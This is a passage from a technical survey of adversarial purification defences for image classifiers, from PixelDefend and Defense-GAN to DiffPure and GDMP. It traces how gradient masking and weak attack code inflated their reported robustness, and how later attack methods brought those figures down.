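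If the radius ε_defend is smaller than the attacker's budget, the original image may be out of reach. If it is very large, every input turns into the image to which the model assigns the highest probability. Song and colleagues chose 16/255 on CIFAR-10, so after an attack of 8/255, the repaired image can differ from the original by up to 24/255.

PixelDefend also has an adaptive version that leaves an image alone if it is already probable enough. This version changed clean images less, but its threshold was set using knowledge of the attacks, so it no longer defended against unknown attacks in the same sense.

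The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one network, a ResNet. Each figure is the accuracy under the most effective of five attacks, all designed against the classifier without taking PixelDefend into account.

| Defence | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack | 91% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with a multi-step attack | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
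| PixelDefend | 85–88% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| PixelDefend and one-step adversarial training | 86–88% | 81% | 69% | 56% |

The combination in the last row performs much better than either defence alone. Song and colleagues suggest that the repaired images are still imperfect and that an adversarially trained network tolerates the remaining errors.

Song and colleagues could repair only 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on a graphics card, even with a fast method of generating images from a PixelCNN. At that rate, repairing the test set of 10,000 images would take about 46 minutes.

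PixelDefend tried to attack its repair step and classifier together. It wrote out the repair as one very deep network and computed the gradient, but the gradient shrank to almost nothing on the way back to the input. After about ten hours, the attack had produced 100 images identical to the originals. The paper took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find, and invited others to try.

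### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took up the challenge in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference, ICLR 2018, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, which can arise in three ways:

- Shattered gradients occur when a step has no useful derivative. PixelDefend's choice of the most probable value is such a step, since it stays the same under most small changes to the input and then jumps.
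- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, as in the attack that Song and colleagues attempted.

For a step without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues compute the output with the real step but use a smooth stand-in when they compute the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Let g be the repair and f the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the classifier's loss. The simplest stand-in for g is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged, and this gives

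∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker still has to run the real repair at every step, because approximating the repair's output as well as its gradient was completely ineffective against PixelDefend. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors largely average out.

A good projection is easy to approximate in this way because it has to leave natural images almost unchanged to preserve clean accuracy. Suppose g moves no input in some region by more than τ. Then g(x) − g(x′) differs from x − x′ by at most 2τ, so g behaves like the identity over distances much larger than τ, however jagged it is on a small scale. The defender could break the approximation by changing images more, but that would reduce clean accuracy.

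An exact projection raises a subtler point. Near the manifold, the true gradient contains only v_T, the tangential part of the classifier's own gradient v. The stand-in gives the attacker all of v. Since

v · v_T = |v_T|²

is never negative, a small step along v still raises the loss whenever v_T is not zero. The normal part of the step wastes some of the budget, because the projection removes it, but it doesn't send the attack in the wrong direction.

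PixelDefend can change each colour value by up to 16/255, twice the usual attack budget, so these arguments don't guarantee that the identity is a good enough stand-in. Even so, the attack using it cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). In the same study, a classifier trained with Madry and colleagues' multi-step adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under the same budget.

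Randomness requires another technique, expectation over transformation. The attacker tries to raise the average of f over the defence's random draws r. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(g(x, r))] = E[∇ₓ f(g(x, r))]

The attacker can therefore draw several random values, compute a gradient for each and average the gradients. The attacker doesn't need to know which value the defender will draw if one perturbation works for most of them. Carlini and Wagner had used a closely related idea to defeat MagNet when they summed the loss over 32 autoencoders.

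### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN comes closest to a literal projection. The range of its generator G, meaning all the images that G can produce, takes the place of the data manifold. For an input x, the defence searches the latent vectors for

z* = the z that minimises |G(z) − x|²

and gives G(z*) to the classifier instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train than the original kind, on natural images. They started the search from R random latent vectors and took L steps of gradient descent from each, because a single search can get stuck far from the best match.

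Defense-GAN's main tests used L = 200 and R = 10, so each image took 2,000 gradient steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the generator. MagNet's reformer needs only one pass through a very small network.

How much the generator can produce affects the result in two opposite ways. Let a be the distance from the clean image to the generator's range, and e the length of the perturbation. By the same triangle inequality as for an exact projection, the output of a perfect search is at most

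a + 2e

from the clean image. If the generator covers too little of the data, a is large, and the defence distorts images even without an attack. A generator trained on digits might have no good match for an unusual 7, for example, and the nearest output might be a 1.

A generator that can produce too many images causes the opposite problem. If it could produce every possible image, *a* would be zero, but the closest match to an attacked image would be that image itself, with the perturbation intact. A useful generator has to reproduce all natural images and hardly any others, but a generator whose set of inputs is connected also produces images in the gaps between classes.

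Samangouei and colleagues saw signs of both problems. With more search steps, Defense-GAN reproduced clean images better and classified them more accurately. Under attack, accuracy rose at first but fell beyond a certain number of steps, because the search began to reproduce some of the perturbation. Stopping the search early limits how much of the perturbation it reproduces. They acknowledge that L and R may be hard to set without knowing the attack, and that a poorly trained GAN would do badly on both clean and attacked images.

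Defense-GAN reported excellent results. On handwritten digits, a one-step attack with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced one undefended classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%. With Defense-GAN, accuracy was 98.8%, even though the attacker knew the defence and its random starting points. Against a stronger attack that minimises the L2 length of the perturbation, accuracy was 98.9%. On pictures of clothing, the defended classifier's accuracy under the one-step attack was 87.9%. The adversarially trained networks used for comparison were a weak baseline because they had been trained only on one-step attacks.

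Other figures in the same study suggest gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of it, including an attacker with less information doing more damage. Samangouei and colleagues also tested an attacker who couldn't see the classifier or the defence and computed the one-step attack on a substitute network. The table compares the results for the same classifier, budget and search settings, with substitute figures for two different networks.

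| Dataset | Attacker with full knowledge | Attacker with a substitute network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.8% | 93.1% and 91.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 87.9% | 58.6% and 47.9% |

An attacker with full knowledge could have used the same substitute networks, so the true accuracy under full knowledge can't be higher than the accuracy against attacks made with those networks. The gradient through 200 steps of search must have been a poor guide for the attack.

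The effect of the search length L fits this explanation. When Samangouei and colleagues reduced L from 200 to 25, accuracy against the attacker with full knowledge fell from 98.8% to 94.7%. They concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust. A longer search also makes the gradient harder to compute, which could produce the same result without any gain in robustness.

Athalye and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on handwritten digits to 55%, with an L2 distortion of 0.005, normalised by the number of pixels. Defense-GAN's reported accuracy of 98.9% came from an attack with no fixed budget, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Defense-GAN still kept the highest accuracy of the seven defences that relied on masked gradients, but it was the only one of them tested on digits, a much easier task than the others.

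"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" also reports that the principle behind Defense-GAN, projecting inputs onto the range of a generator, has 0% accuracy under attack. The attacker can search over latent vectors instead of pixels. Any image found this way is already in the generator's range, so a perfect projection returns it unchanged. The attacker also only needs to differentiate through the generator and the classifier, not through the projection's search.

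In practice, Defense-GAN's search often misses the attacker's latent vector and returns some other image, which the classifier may label correctly. Some of the remaining 55% is therefore due to the inexact search, and a better search would make this particular attack succeed more often.

### Training on the generator's own mistakes

In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas, Daskalakis and Dimakis tried to remove the errors that remain after projection. They searched for pairs of latent vectors, z and z′, whose images G(z) and G(z′) are very close together but get different labels from the classifier. If the images are close enough to show the same thing, at least one of the labels is wrong.

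The search can move both latent vectors at once and doesn't have to start from a natural image, so it can find weak places anywhere in the range, including far from the training data. The defender then trains the classifier to give both members of each pair the same label, and repeats the search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares alternating attack and training in this way with ordinary adversarial training, which searches among pixel changes.

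In this defence, projection deals with perturbations that leave the generator's range, and the extra training deals with those that stay inside it. Both are needed, since training on latent attacks alone gave Lin and colleagues' classifier almost no protection against pixel attacks.

*Fortified Networks* (2018) credited earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues with showing that training with on-manifold adversarial examples is an effective defence. But this training corrects mistakes only on images the generator can produce. It doesn't bring the generator's output any closer to the real data, and the defender still has to find the nearest point in the generator's range for every input.

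### Random steps towards the data

Later researchers kept the idea of moving inputs towards natural images but no longer insisted on finding the nearest one. Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, let the input take a random walk that drifts towards more probable images. Each step of their method, MALADE, has the form

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · s(xₜ) + random noise

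where α is the step size and s is the score, which a denoising autoencoder estimates through the correction it makes to the image.

Following an ordinary score can move an image into the wrong class. In one example, the classifier mistook a perturbed 6 for an 8. Following the score removed the adversarial pattern but also changed the image until the classifier labelled it a 5. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore average separate scores for each class, giving more weight to classes that seem likely for the current image. They obtain this average by adding a classification term to the autoencoder's training objective.

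The weights depend on a classifier's output for an image that an attacker may have altered. The theorem behind the method assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct, but on adversarial examples they are wrong. Even so, on digits the class-aware walk was considerably more accurate than one that used the ordinary score.

Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the randomness itself is a defence, because the walk can end anywhere among images of the right class and an attacker can't steer it to a particular weak spot. They tested this with the techniques of Athalye and colleagues. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the strongest attack reduced MALADE's accuracy to 82.48%, compared with 93.71% for an adversarially trained network and 91.54% for the two defences together. With changes of up to 0.4, which were larger than any the adversarially trained network had seen in training, that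 network's accuracy fell to 0.02%, compared with 62.15% for MALADE and 80.65% for the combination.

The results didn't carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, MALADE alone had an accuracy of 0.48%. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy from 32.86% to 33.89%. This small gain was measured against a standard attack, not the specialised ones that had done the most damage on digits. The failure may be due to a poorly learned score rather than the random walk. Later purifiers also used noise and a learned score, but replaced the small autoencoder with a diffusion model.

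### An autoencoder inside adversarial training

MagNet's autoencoder reappeared eight years later in Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*. They first train an autoencoder M on natural images and then place it in front of the classifier F during adversarial training. In each round, they do the following:

1. Find the perturbation δ within the budget that most raises the loss of F(M(x + δ)).
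2. Adjust F to label M(x + δ) correctly, without changing M.

The classifier therefore learns from repaired adversarial images and can adapt to whatever the autoencoder fails to remove, but an existing classifier has to be retrained. MagNet avoided retraining by putting its reformer in front of a classifier that had never seen reformed images. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder again has only three small layers and doesn't reduce the resolution.

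The table gives their accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD is a standard multi-step attack, and AutoAttack combines several attacks and is stronger.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.75% | 82.34% |
| One-step attack | 58.72% | 79.21% |
| PGD | 53.51% | 82.19% |
| AutoAttack | 48.45% | 82.20% |
| PGD computed on another network | 61.27% | 61.13% |
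| AutoAttack computed on another network | 61.94% | 63.96% |

AutoAttack appears to lower the defended classifier's accuracy by only 0.14 points. If this were its true robustness, a fairly small network would beat the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, which scores 75.28%. The other rows are evidence against this. The one-step attack does more damage than the multi-step ones, and attacks computed on a different network do far more. Both are on the list of warning signs for masked gradients.

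Li and colleagues largely explain the result themselves. They state that the autoencoder "must remain undetected by the adversary", because an attacker who knows about it can attack it and the classifier together. As precautions, they choose one autoencoder at random from a large set and keep others in reserve as replacements. MagNet had relied on the same kind of secrecy, and Carlini and Wagner had defeated it by training their own autoencoders.

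The attacks computed on another network better indicate what the autoencoder contributes. They show that the defended classifier's robust accuracy is at most 61.13%, slightly less than the 61.27% of the classifier without the autoencoder under the same attack. When Li and colleagues trained for 200 rounds instead of 110, the autoencoder raised accuracy against these attacks by 2.3 points for PGD and 5.2 for AutoAttack. The autoencoder may therefore help a little, but most of the protection comes from adversarial training.

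## DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model

Diffusion models learn the score at every noise level, using far larger networks than MALADE's autoencoder. By 2021, diffusion models were generating better images than GANs, and in 2022 Nie and colleagues used them to build DiffPure.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model has a forward process that turns an image into noise. Time t runs from 0 to 1, and the noisy image at time t is

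x(t) = √a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · noise

where the noise is a separate standard Gaussian number for each colour value. The factor a(t) falls from 1 at the start to almost 0 at the end, so the image fades as the noise grows.

To train the network s, researchers take a natural image, pick a random t, draw the noise and compute x(t). The network receives x(t) and t, and its target is −noise / √(1 − a(t)). It can't recover the noise exactly, so its best output is the average of all the targets consistent with x(t) and t. This average is the score of the noisy images at time t, which is the gradient of the logarithm of their density. The network is trained only on natural images with Gaussian noise added.

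The reverse process goes back in small steps of length Δ:

x(t − Δ) = x(t) + ½ β(t) Δ · [x(t) + 2 s(x(t), t)] + √(β(t) Δ) · fresh noise

Here β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and a(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds). The x(t) term in the brackets undoes the fading, and the score term removes noise. Because of the fresh noise, the result is a random draw from the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, rather than a blurred average of them.

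To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1. DiffPure starts part of the way along:

1. Choose a time t* and add noise to the input, attacked or not, with the forward formula.
2. Run the reverse process from t* to 0. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise is essential. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) points out that the process has a deterministic version, and that running this version forward and then back returns the input exactly, with the attack still in it.

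For the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. Their β(t) rises linearly. With the usual values, which correspond to 0.0001 at the first of 1,000 steps and 0.02 at the last, a(0.1) is about 0.90. Dividing x(t) by √a(t) restores the image to full strength and leaves noise with standard deviation

σ = √((1 − a) / a)

which is 0.34 at t* = 0.1. These models usually rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1 the noise is 0.17, or 43 of the 255 steps. That is more than five times a perturbation of 8 steps.

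### The divergence argument

Nie and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how well one can tell two distributions apart and is zero when they are identical. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of adversarial ones, and let p_t and q_t be the distributions after the forward process has run for time t. The KL divergence between p_t and q_t falls as t increases, unless the two are already identical. The proof assumes only that both densities are smooth and fade quickly at large distances.

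The theorem is correct, but it applies to any two such distributions. Noise also shrinks the divergence between the distributions of cat pictures and lorry pictures, so the theorem doesn't show that noise will remove the attack before it removes the information that identifies the class.

It also doesn't say how small the divergence is at t*. For a single image and a fixed perturbation δ, the divergence between the two noisy versions is exactly

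|δ|² / (2σ²)

A full 8/255 perturbation has a length of 1.74, so at t* = 0.1 the divergence is about 52. Someone who knew both images could identify which one had been noised more than 99.99% of the time. The noise is five times as strong as the attack at each pixel, but ten times weaker along the attack's direction, because the noise is spread over 3,072 dimensions. The divergence between the whole distributions can't exceed the average for such pairs of images and may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

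If the noise made the clean and adversarial images indistinguishable, even a reverse process with a poor score estimate would treat them alike, because no later processing can increase the divergence between them. For a full-strength attack, the noise would need a σ at least comparable to 1.74. The usual schedule reaches that level at about t = 0.5, when the noise is larger than the range of pixel values.

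At the noise levels DiffPure uses, the adversarial perturbation is still present after noise is added, so the reverse process has to remove it. This works only if the learned score is accurate on noisy adversarial images, which the model was not trained on.

### The density argument

A later theorem describes where an ideal reverse process ends. It comes from Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, several of whom had also worked on DiffPure. If the process starts from an attacked image x_a, scaled by √a but without fresh noise, the probability density of the output x is proportional to

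p(x) · exp(−|x − x_a|² / (2σ²))

This is Bayes' rule. The first factor is how common x is among natural images, and the second is how likely the forward process is to turn x into the starting point. DiffPure adds noise before denoising, so its distance penalty is centred on the noisy image rather than on x_a.

An ideal output is always a natural image, because p(x) is zero for everything else. It need not belong to the right class. Xiao and colleagues consider the single most probable output and work out when the clean image x₀ beats a rival x₁ from another class:

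(x_a − x₀) · (x₁ − x₀) < σ² · log(p(x₀) / p(x₁)) + |x₁ − x₀|² / 2

If the two images are equally common, the limit is the halfway point, as with an exact projection. If the rival image is more common, the limit moves towards the clean image, and moves further as the noise grows.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival is a distance of 5 away and 3.3% more probable per colour value, which makes it about e¹⁰⁰ times more probable over 3,072 values. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the rival then needs a perturbation of length 2.35 at t* = 0.05, 1.92 at t* = 0.1 and 1.15 at t* = 0.15. A perturbation of length 1.74 would fail at the first two settings and succeed at the third, so extra noise can change the class of an image that less noise would have repaired.

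The formula assumes a perfect score function. Xiao and colleagues add a theorem meant to cover learned score functions, in which the divergence between the ideal and actual outputs equals a weighted average of the score's squared error. That average is taken over noisy natural images, much as in training, but the result for a particular attacked image depends on the error along the reverse paths that start from that image. As with any learned projection, the worst error can be large even when the average error is small.

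### How much noise to add

According to the density formula, DiffPure would need very little noise if its score were perfect. As σ shrinks, the distance penalty dominates, and the ideal output becomes the nearest natural image, which is the exact projection. DiffPure needs more noise because its learned score is imperfect.

The network is trained on inputs that are as far from the natural images as the noise for time t puts them. An attack adds to that distance. The table shows the noise on the usual schedule and the extra distance that an attack adds by changing every colour value by 8 steps, assuming that the perturbation is at right angles to the noise and to the manifold.

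| t* | a(t*) | Noise per colour value, in steps of 255 | Noise ÷ attack | Extra distance due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 6 | 0.7 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 22 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 43 | 5.4 | 1.7% |
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 66 | 8.3 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 157 | 20 | 0.1% |

At t* = 0.01, the network is set to remove a small amount of noise but receives a far noisier image, so a large part of the attack can survive. At t* = 0.1, the attacked image looks like a natural image with 1.7% too much noise, which is close to the images the network was trained on. This explains how DiffPure can remove a typical perturbation even though the noise doesn't hide it. A perturbation designed to push the reverse process in a harmful direction may still succeed.

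Too much noise destroys the content. Nie and colleagues express this in a second theorem, which bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. With probability at least 1 − η, it is at most

|δ| + σ(t*) · C + γ(t*) · S

where C is slightly more than √(2D) for an image with D values, γ(t*) is half the integral of β up to t*, and S is twice the greatest length the score can have. The last two terms grow with t*. As a guarantee the bound is very weak. At t* = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the middle term alone is about 14, eight times the length of the perturbation. The proof adds the length of the noise to the length of the network's correction, although the correction is there to cancel the noise.

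In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell, which is consistent with the trade-off. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.075 for the L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 0.15 for ImageNet, and 0.4 or 0.5 for CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution portraits. Large images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. The best t* also depended on the attack, so a defender who has to set it in advance must assume how strong the attack will be.

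On handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that only a narrow range of t* values worked well with the usual schedule, while almost any value worked with a schedule that adds noise without fading the image. Part of this difference is due to timing, since dividing the usual schedule's noisy images by √a gives the same images that the other schedule produces at different times.

### The results reported in 2022

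Nie and colleagues wanted to attack DiffPure with its true gradient. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate image, so its memory use grows with the number of reverse steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which keeps memory use constant by solving a second equation from the output back to the noisy input and recomputing the intermediate images along the way. On a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, smaller steps reduced the error in this gradient.

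Their main attack was AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over 20 random runs of the defence. They ran its standard version and its version for randomised defences, and reported the lower robust accuracy. The attacks needed so much computation that they measured robust accuracy on 512 random test images. The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained network they listed that had the same architecture and used no extra training data.

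| Test | Classifier | DiffPure, no attack | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

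These were the best scores any purification defence had reported under a strong attack, but later tests with better attacks gave much lower ones. Even in 2022, DiffPure led adversarial training by only a quarter of a point under the L2 budget, and it was slightly behind on a larger network. The 512 images were also a little easier than the full test set. The network that scored 65.24% on them scores 63.44% on the public leaderboard.

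DiffPure's results looked more reassuring than Defense-GAN's in one respect, because attackers with more knowledge did more damage. On CIFAR-10, an attack on the bare classifier left DiffPure with 89.58% accuracy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 85.42%. An attack that tried only to make the diffusion model distort the image left 85.04%, and one that replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity left 81.40%. Nie and colleagues took the Square Attack result as evidence that DiffPure doesn't rely on gradient masking. That result makes severe masking less likely, but a gradient-based attack can outperform these weaker attacks even if its gradient is far from the best an attacker could use.

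Nie and colleagues kept the random first step but replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggest that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it also makes the gradient harder to estimate, which could produce the same gap. When Zhang and colleagues varied the randomness of the reverse process on handwritten digits, it made much less difference. Robust accuracy was 90.51% with no randomness, 93.36% at three quarters of the usual strength and 92.98% at full strength.

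### Other attacks and other generators

The strongest case for DiffPure in 2022 was its performance across several kinds of attack. Nie and colleagues compared it with networks that had each trained on one kind, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and t* = 0.125 throughout. The L2 budget was 1, twice the usual one. One of the other attacks, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

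| Defence | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The figures for adversarial training come from earlier publications, and these networks were weaker than the best of the time. Still, each did badly on at least one attack it had not been trained on, whereas DiffPure was not trained on any attacks. Combining the two approaches, by giving purified images to an adversarially trained classifier, raised robust accuracy further.

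On the portraits, Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with defences that use older generators. They attacked each defence with perturbations of up to 16/255, substituting the identity function for the defence when computing gradients. With a classifier that detects eyeglasses, searching for the closest output of StyleGAN2, an approach much like Defense-GAN's, gave 10.80% robust accuracy. Finding the latent vector with a trained network instead gave 75.00%, and DiffPure reached 90.63%. On the harder task of detecting a smile, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 59.12%, compared with 40.40% for the best alternative.

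DiffPure increased the time to classify one CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 seconds to 10.56 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. Processed one at a time, the 10,000 test images would take about 29 hours. The running time is proportional to t*, so adding more noise slows classification as well as lowering clean accuracy.

Taking fewer, larger steps can reduce the computation needed. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of steps on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 25, robust accuracy in their test fell only from 89.32% to 88.04%. The same change made images generated from pure noise much worse, raising their FID score from 4.2 to 22.4. They suggest that purification is less affected by the reduction in steps because it starts from an image with only a little noise.

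### Guidance towards the input

In the same month, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar defence, GDMP, in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*. Strong noise removes more of the attack, but the reverse process may then produce a different picture. They try to relax this trade-off by using the attacked image to guide the reverse process, since it is still close to the clean image in pixel values.

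At each reverse step, GDMP adds noise to the attacked image up to the current level and compares the result with the image it is purifying. It then shifts the next step by

−s · Σ · ∇D

where D is a measure of the difference between the two, Σ is the variance of the step and s is the strength of the guidance. If D is the mean squared error, the shift is simply a pull towards the noisy attacked image.

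A strong pull would bring the attack back as well. Wang and colleagues therefore make s proportional to the ratio of the noise to the largest permitted perturbation,

s = c · 3√(1 − a) / (ε√a)

with ε the attack budget and c a constant they tune by hand. The pull is strong at first, when the noise is large compared with the attack, and fades towards the end. In terms of the density formula, guidance acts like a second distance penalty, centred on the attacked image. It keeps the output close to the right picture only as long as the attacked image is a good guide to it.

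GDMP also purifies an image several times, with less noise per round, so that later rounds can remove any perturbation that earlier ones left. Its main test on CIFAR-10 used four rounds, each with 36 of the 1,000 diffusion steps. At step 36, the noise is only about twice the size of an 8/255 perturbation.

In 2022, GDMP had 93.5% accuracy on clean images and 90.10% against an attacker who didn't know about the purifier. Without guidance, accuracy against that attacker was 88.74%, so most of the protection came from the noise and the repeated rounds. With two rounds of 50 steps, accuracy was 79.57% against an attack that used a substitute for the purifier's gradient. DiffPure's accuracy against the same kind of attack had been about 81%, roughly 11 points higher than its accuracy against AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient, so GDMP's figure probably also overstated its robustness.

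In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim later attacked GDMP with gradients computed through a shortened version of its reverse process. They compared three guidance settings and, according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), found GDMP most robust without guidance.

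## How DiffPure's measured robustness fell under stronger tests

DiffPure's 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended on two choices in the test. Nie and colleagues computed the attacker's gradient with the adjoint method and scored each attacked image on one random run of the defence. When later researchers used better gradients and gave the attacker more than one try, robust accuracy fell below 20%.

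### The gradient through a hundred steps

Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure's 100 steps on CIFAR-10 needs more memory than a graphics card has, so an attacker needs another way to get the gradient. There are three main options:

- The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker backpropagates through this shorter chain. The gradient is exact, but for a slightly different purifier.
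- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step. On the way back, the attacker recomputes one step at a time, takes its gradient and discards the rest. This gives the exact gradient of the real purifier, at the cost of running every step twice.

In 2023, Lee and Kim computed attack gradients through a surrogate process with fewer denoising steps, because 40 GB of memory could hold only about 20 steps. Against DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, a PGD attack left 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the surrogate gradient. AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues had relied on, left 63.60% even with the surrogate gradient, so Lee and Kim recommend PGD with gradients averaged over many runs.

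DiffPure's measured robustness fell mainly under the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the same attack left it with 79.45% robust accuracy, about what Nie and colleagues had reported. One likely reason is that the L-infinity budget allows perturbations with a much larger L2 norm.

GDMP, the guided purifier, did worse than DiffPure. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% under an attack with a substitute gradient to 24.06% under the surrogate gradient. Accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity instead. The guidance may be restoring part of the attack.

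Lee and Kim also contradicted the finding that DiffPure and adversarial training strengthen each other. Adding DiffPure with its usual amount of noise lowered an adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and doubling the number of noising steps lowered it to 52.97%. A less robust classifier lost less, going from 55.32% to 54.02% and then 51.52%.

### Agreement on the single-run score

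*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) divides the purification chain into segments to save memory. Besides raising the classifier's loss, the attack has the added goal of pushing the intermediate images of the purification off course. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with 200 steps of plain PGD, using checkpointing and averaging 20 random runs at each step. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83% on 512 test images. Doubling the runs gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so this attack had probably reached its limit.

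They present the result as a fall from Lee and Kim's 51.13%, but that figure was for WideResNet-70-16, a larger classifier than the one that scored 46.84%. Compared with 46.84%, the exact gradient lowered measured robustness by only about one point. Three groups using different methods had therefore arrived at about 46%, and the surrogate had already exposed most of the weakness that a single run can reveal.

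The checkpointed gradient also helps settle whether DiffPure's randomness protects the classifier or only makes the attacker's gradient less accurate. In the 2022 tests, making the reverse process deterministic lowered robust accuracy by about 31 points. With the checkpointed gradient, Li, Sun and colleagues measured 45.83% with a random reverse process and 41.21% with a deterministic one. This gap is less than 5 points, so most of the apparent benefit of randomness in the earlier tests probably came from the attacker's inaccurate gradient.

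They also found that the deterministic version hardly needed its hundred steps. With a single reverse step, it had 91.80% clean accuracy and 41.41% robust accuracy.

### Errors in the gradient code

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) looked for mismatches in earlier implementations and wrote a corrected version.

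The least visible fault Kassis and colleagues describe is a rounding error. A popular software library for these equations stores the time t in one numerical format, and code that recomputes the steps in another format passes slightly different times to the network. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error grew with the number of steps. At DiffPure's usual setting, the difference between the faulty and correct gradients was as large as the correct gradient. Kassis and colleagues infer from the library's popularity that several earlier attacks probably had this fault.

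The earlier attacks also had more obvious faults. Most averaged the gradient over only 10 or 20 random runs, although its noise kept falling until about 64 runs. Attacks on guided purifiers ignored part of the input's influence. In GDMP, the input serves as both the starting image and the guide at every step, but earlier code tracked only its effect as the starting image.

Missing gradients greatly inflated the measured robustness of MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attacker whose code ignores the guidance gets no useful gradient. The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when a single wrong run counted as a failure.

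### Scoring a defence that gives random answers

DiffPure draws fresh noise for each input, so it can label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let q be the chance that one run gives the wrong label. A single-run test records a success with probability 1 − q. If an attacker can submit the image N times and needs only one failure, the defence survives with probability

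(1 − q)ᴺ

If an adversarial image has a 30% chance of being misclassified on each independent run, the chance that every run classifies it correctly is 70% for one run but under 3% for ten. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *DiffHammer* that single-run tests underestimate the risk from attackers who can submit the same image repeatedly. Their worst-of-N score counts an image as correct only if all N runs classify it correctly.

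The right N depends on how many attempts the application allows an attacker. Wang, Fu and colleagues usually used ten because they reasoned that a login system would block someone after about that many attempts. Kassis and colleagues reply that someone trying to get past a spam filter can often retry indefinitely.

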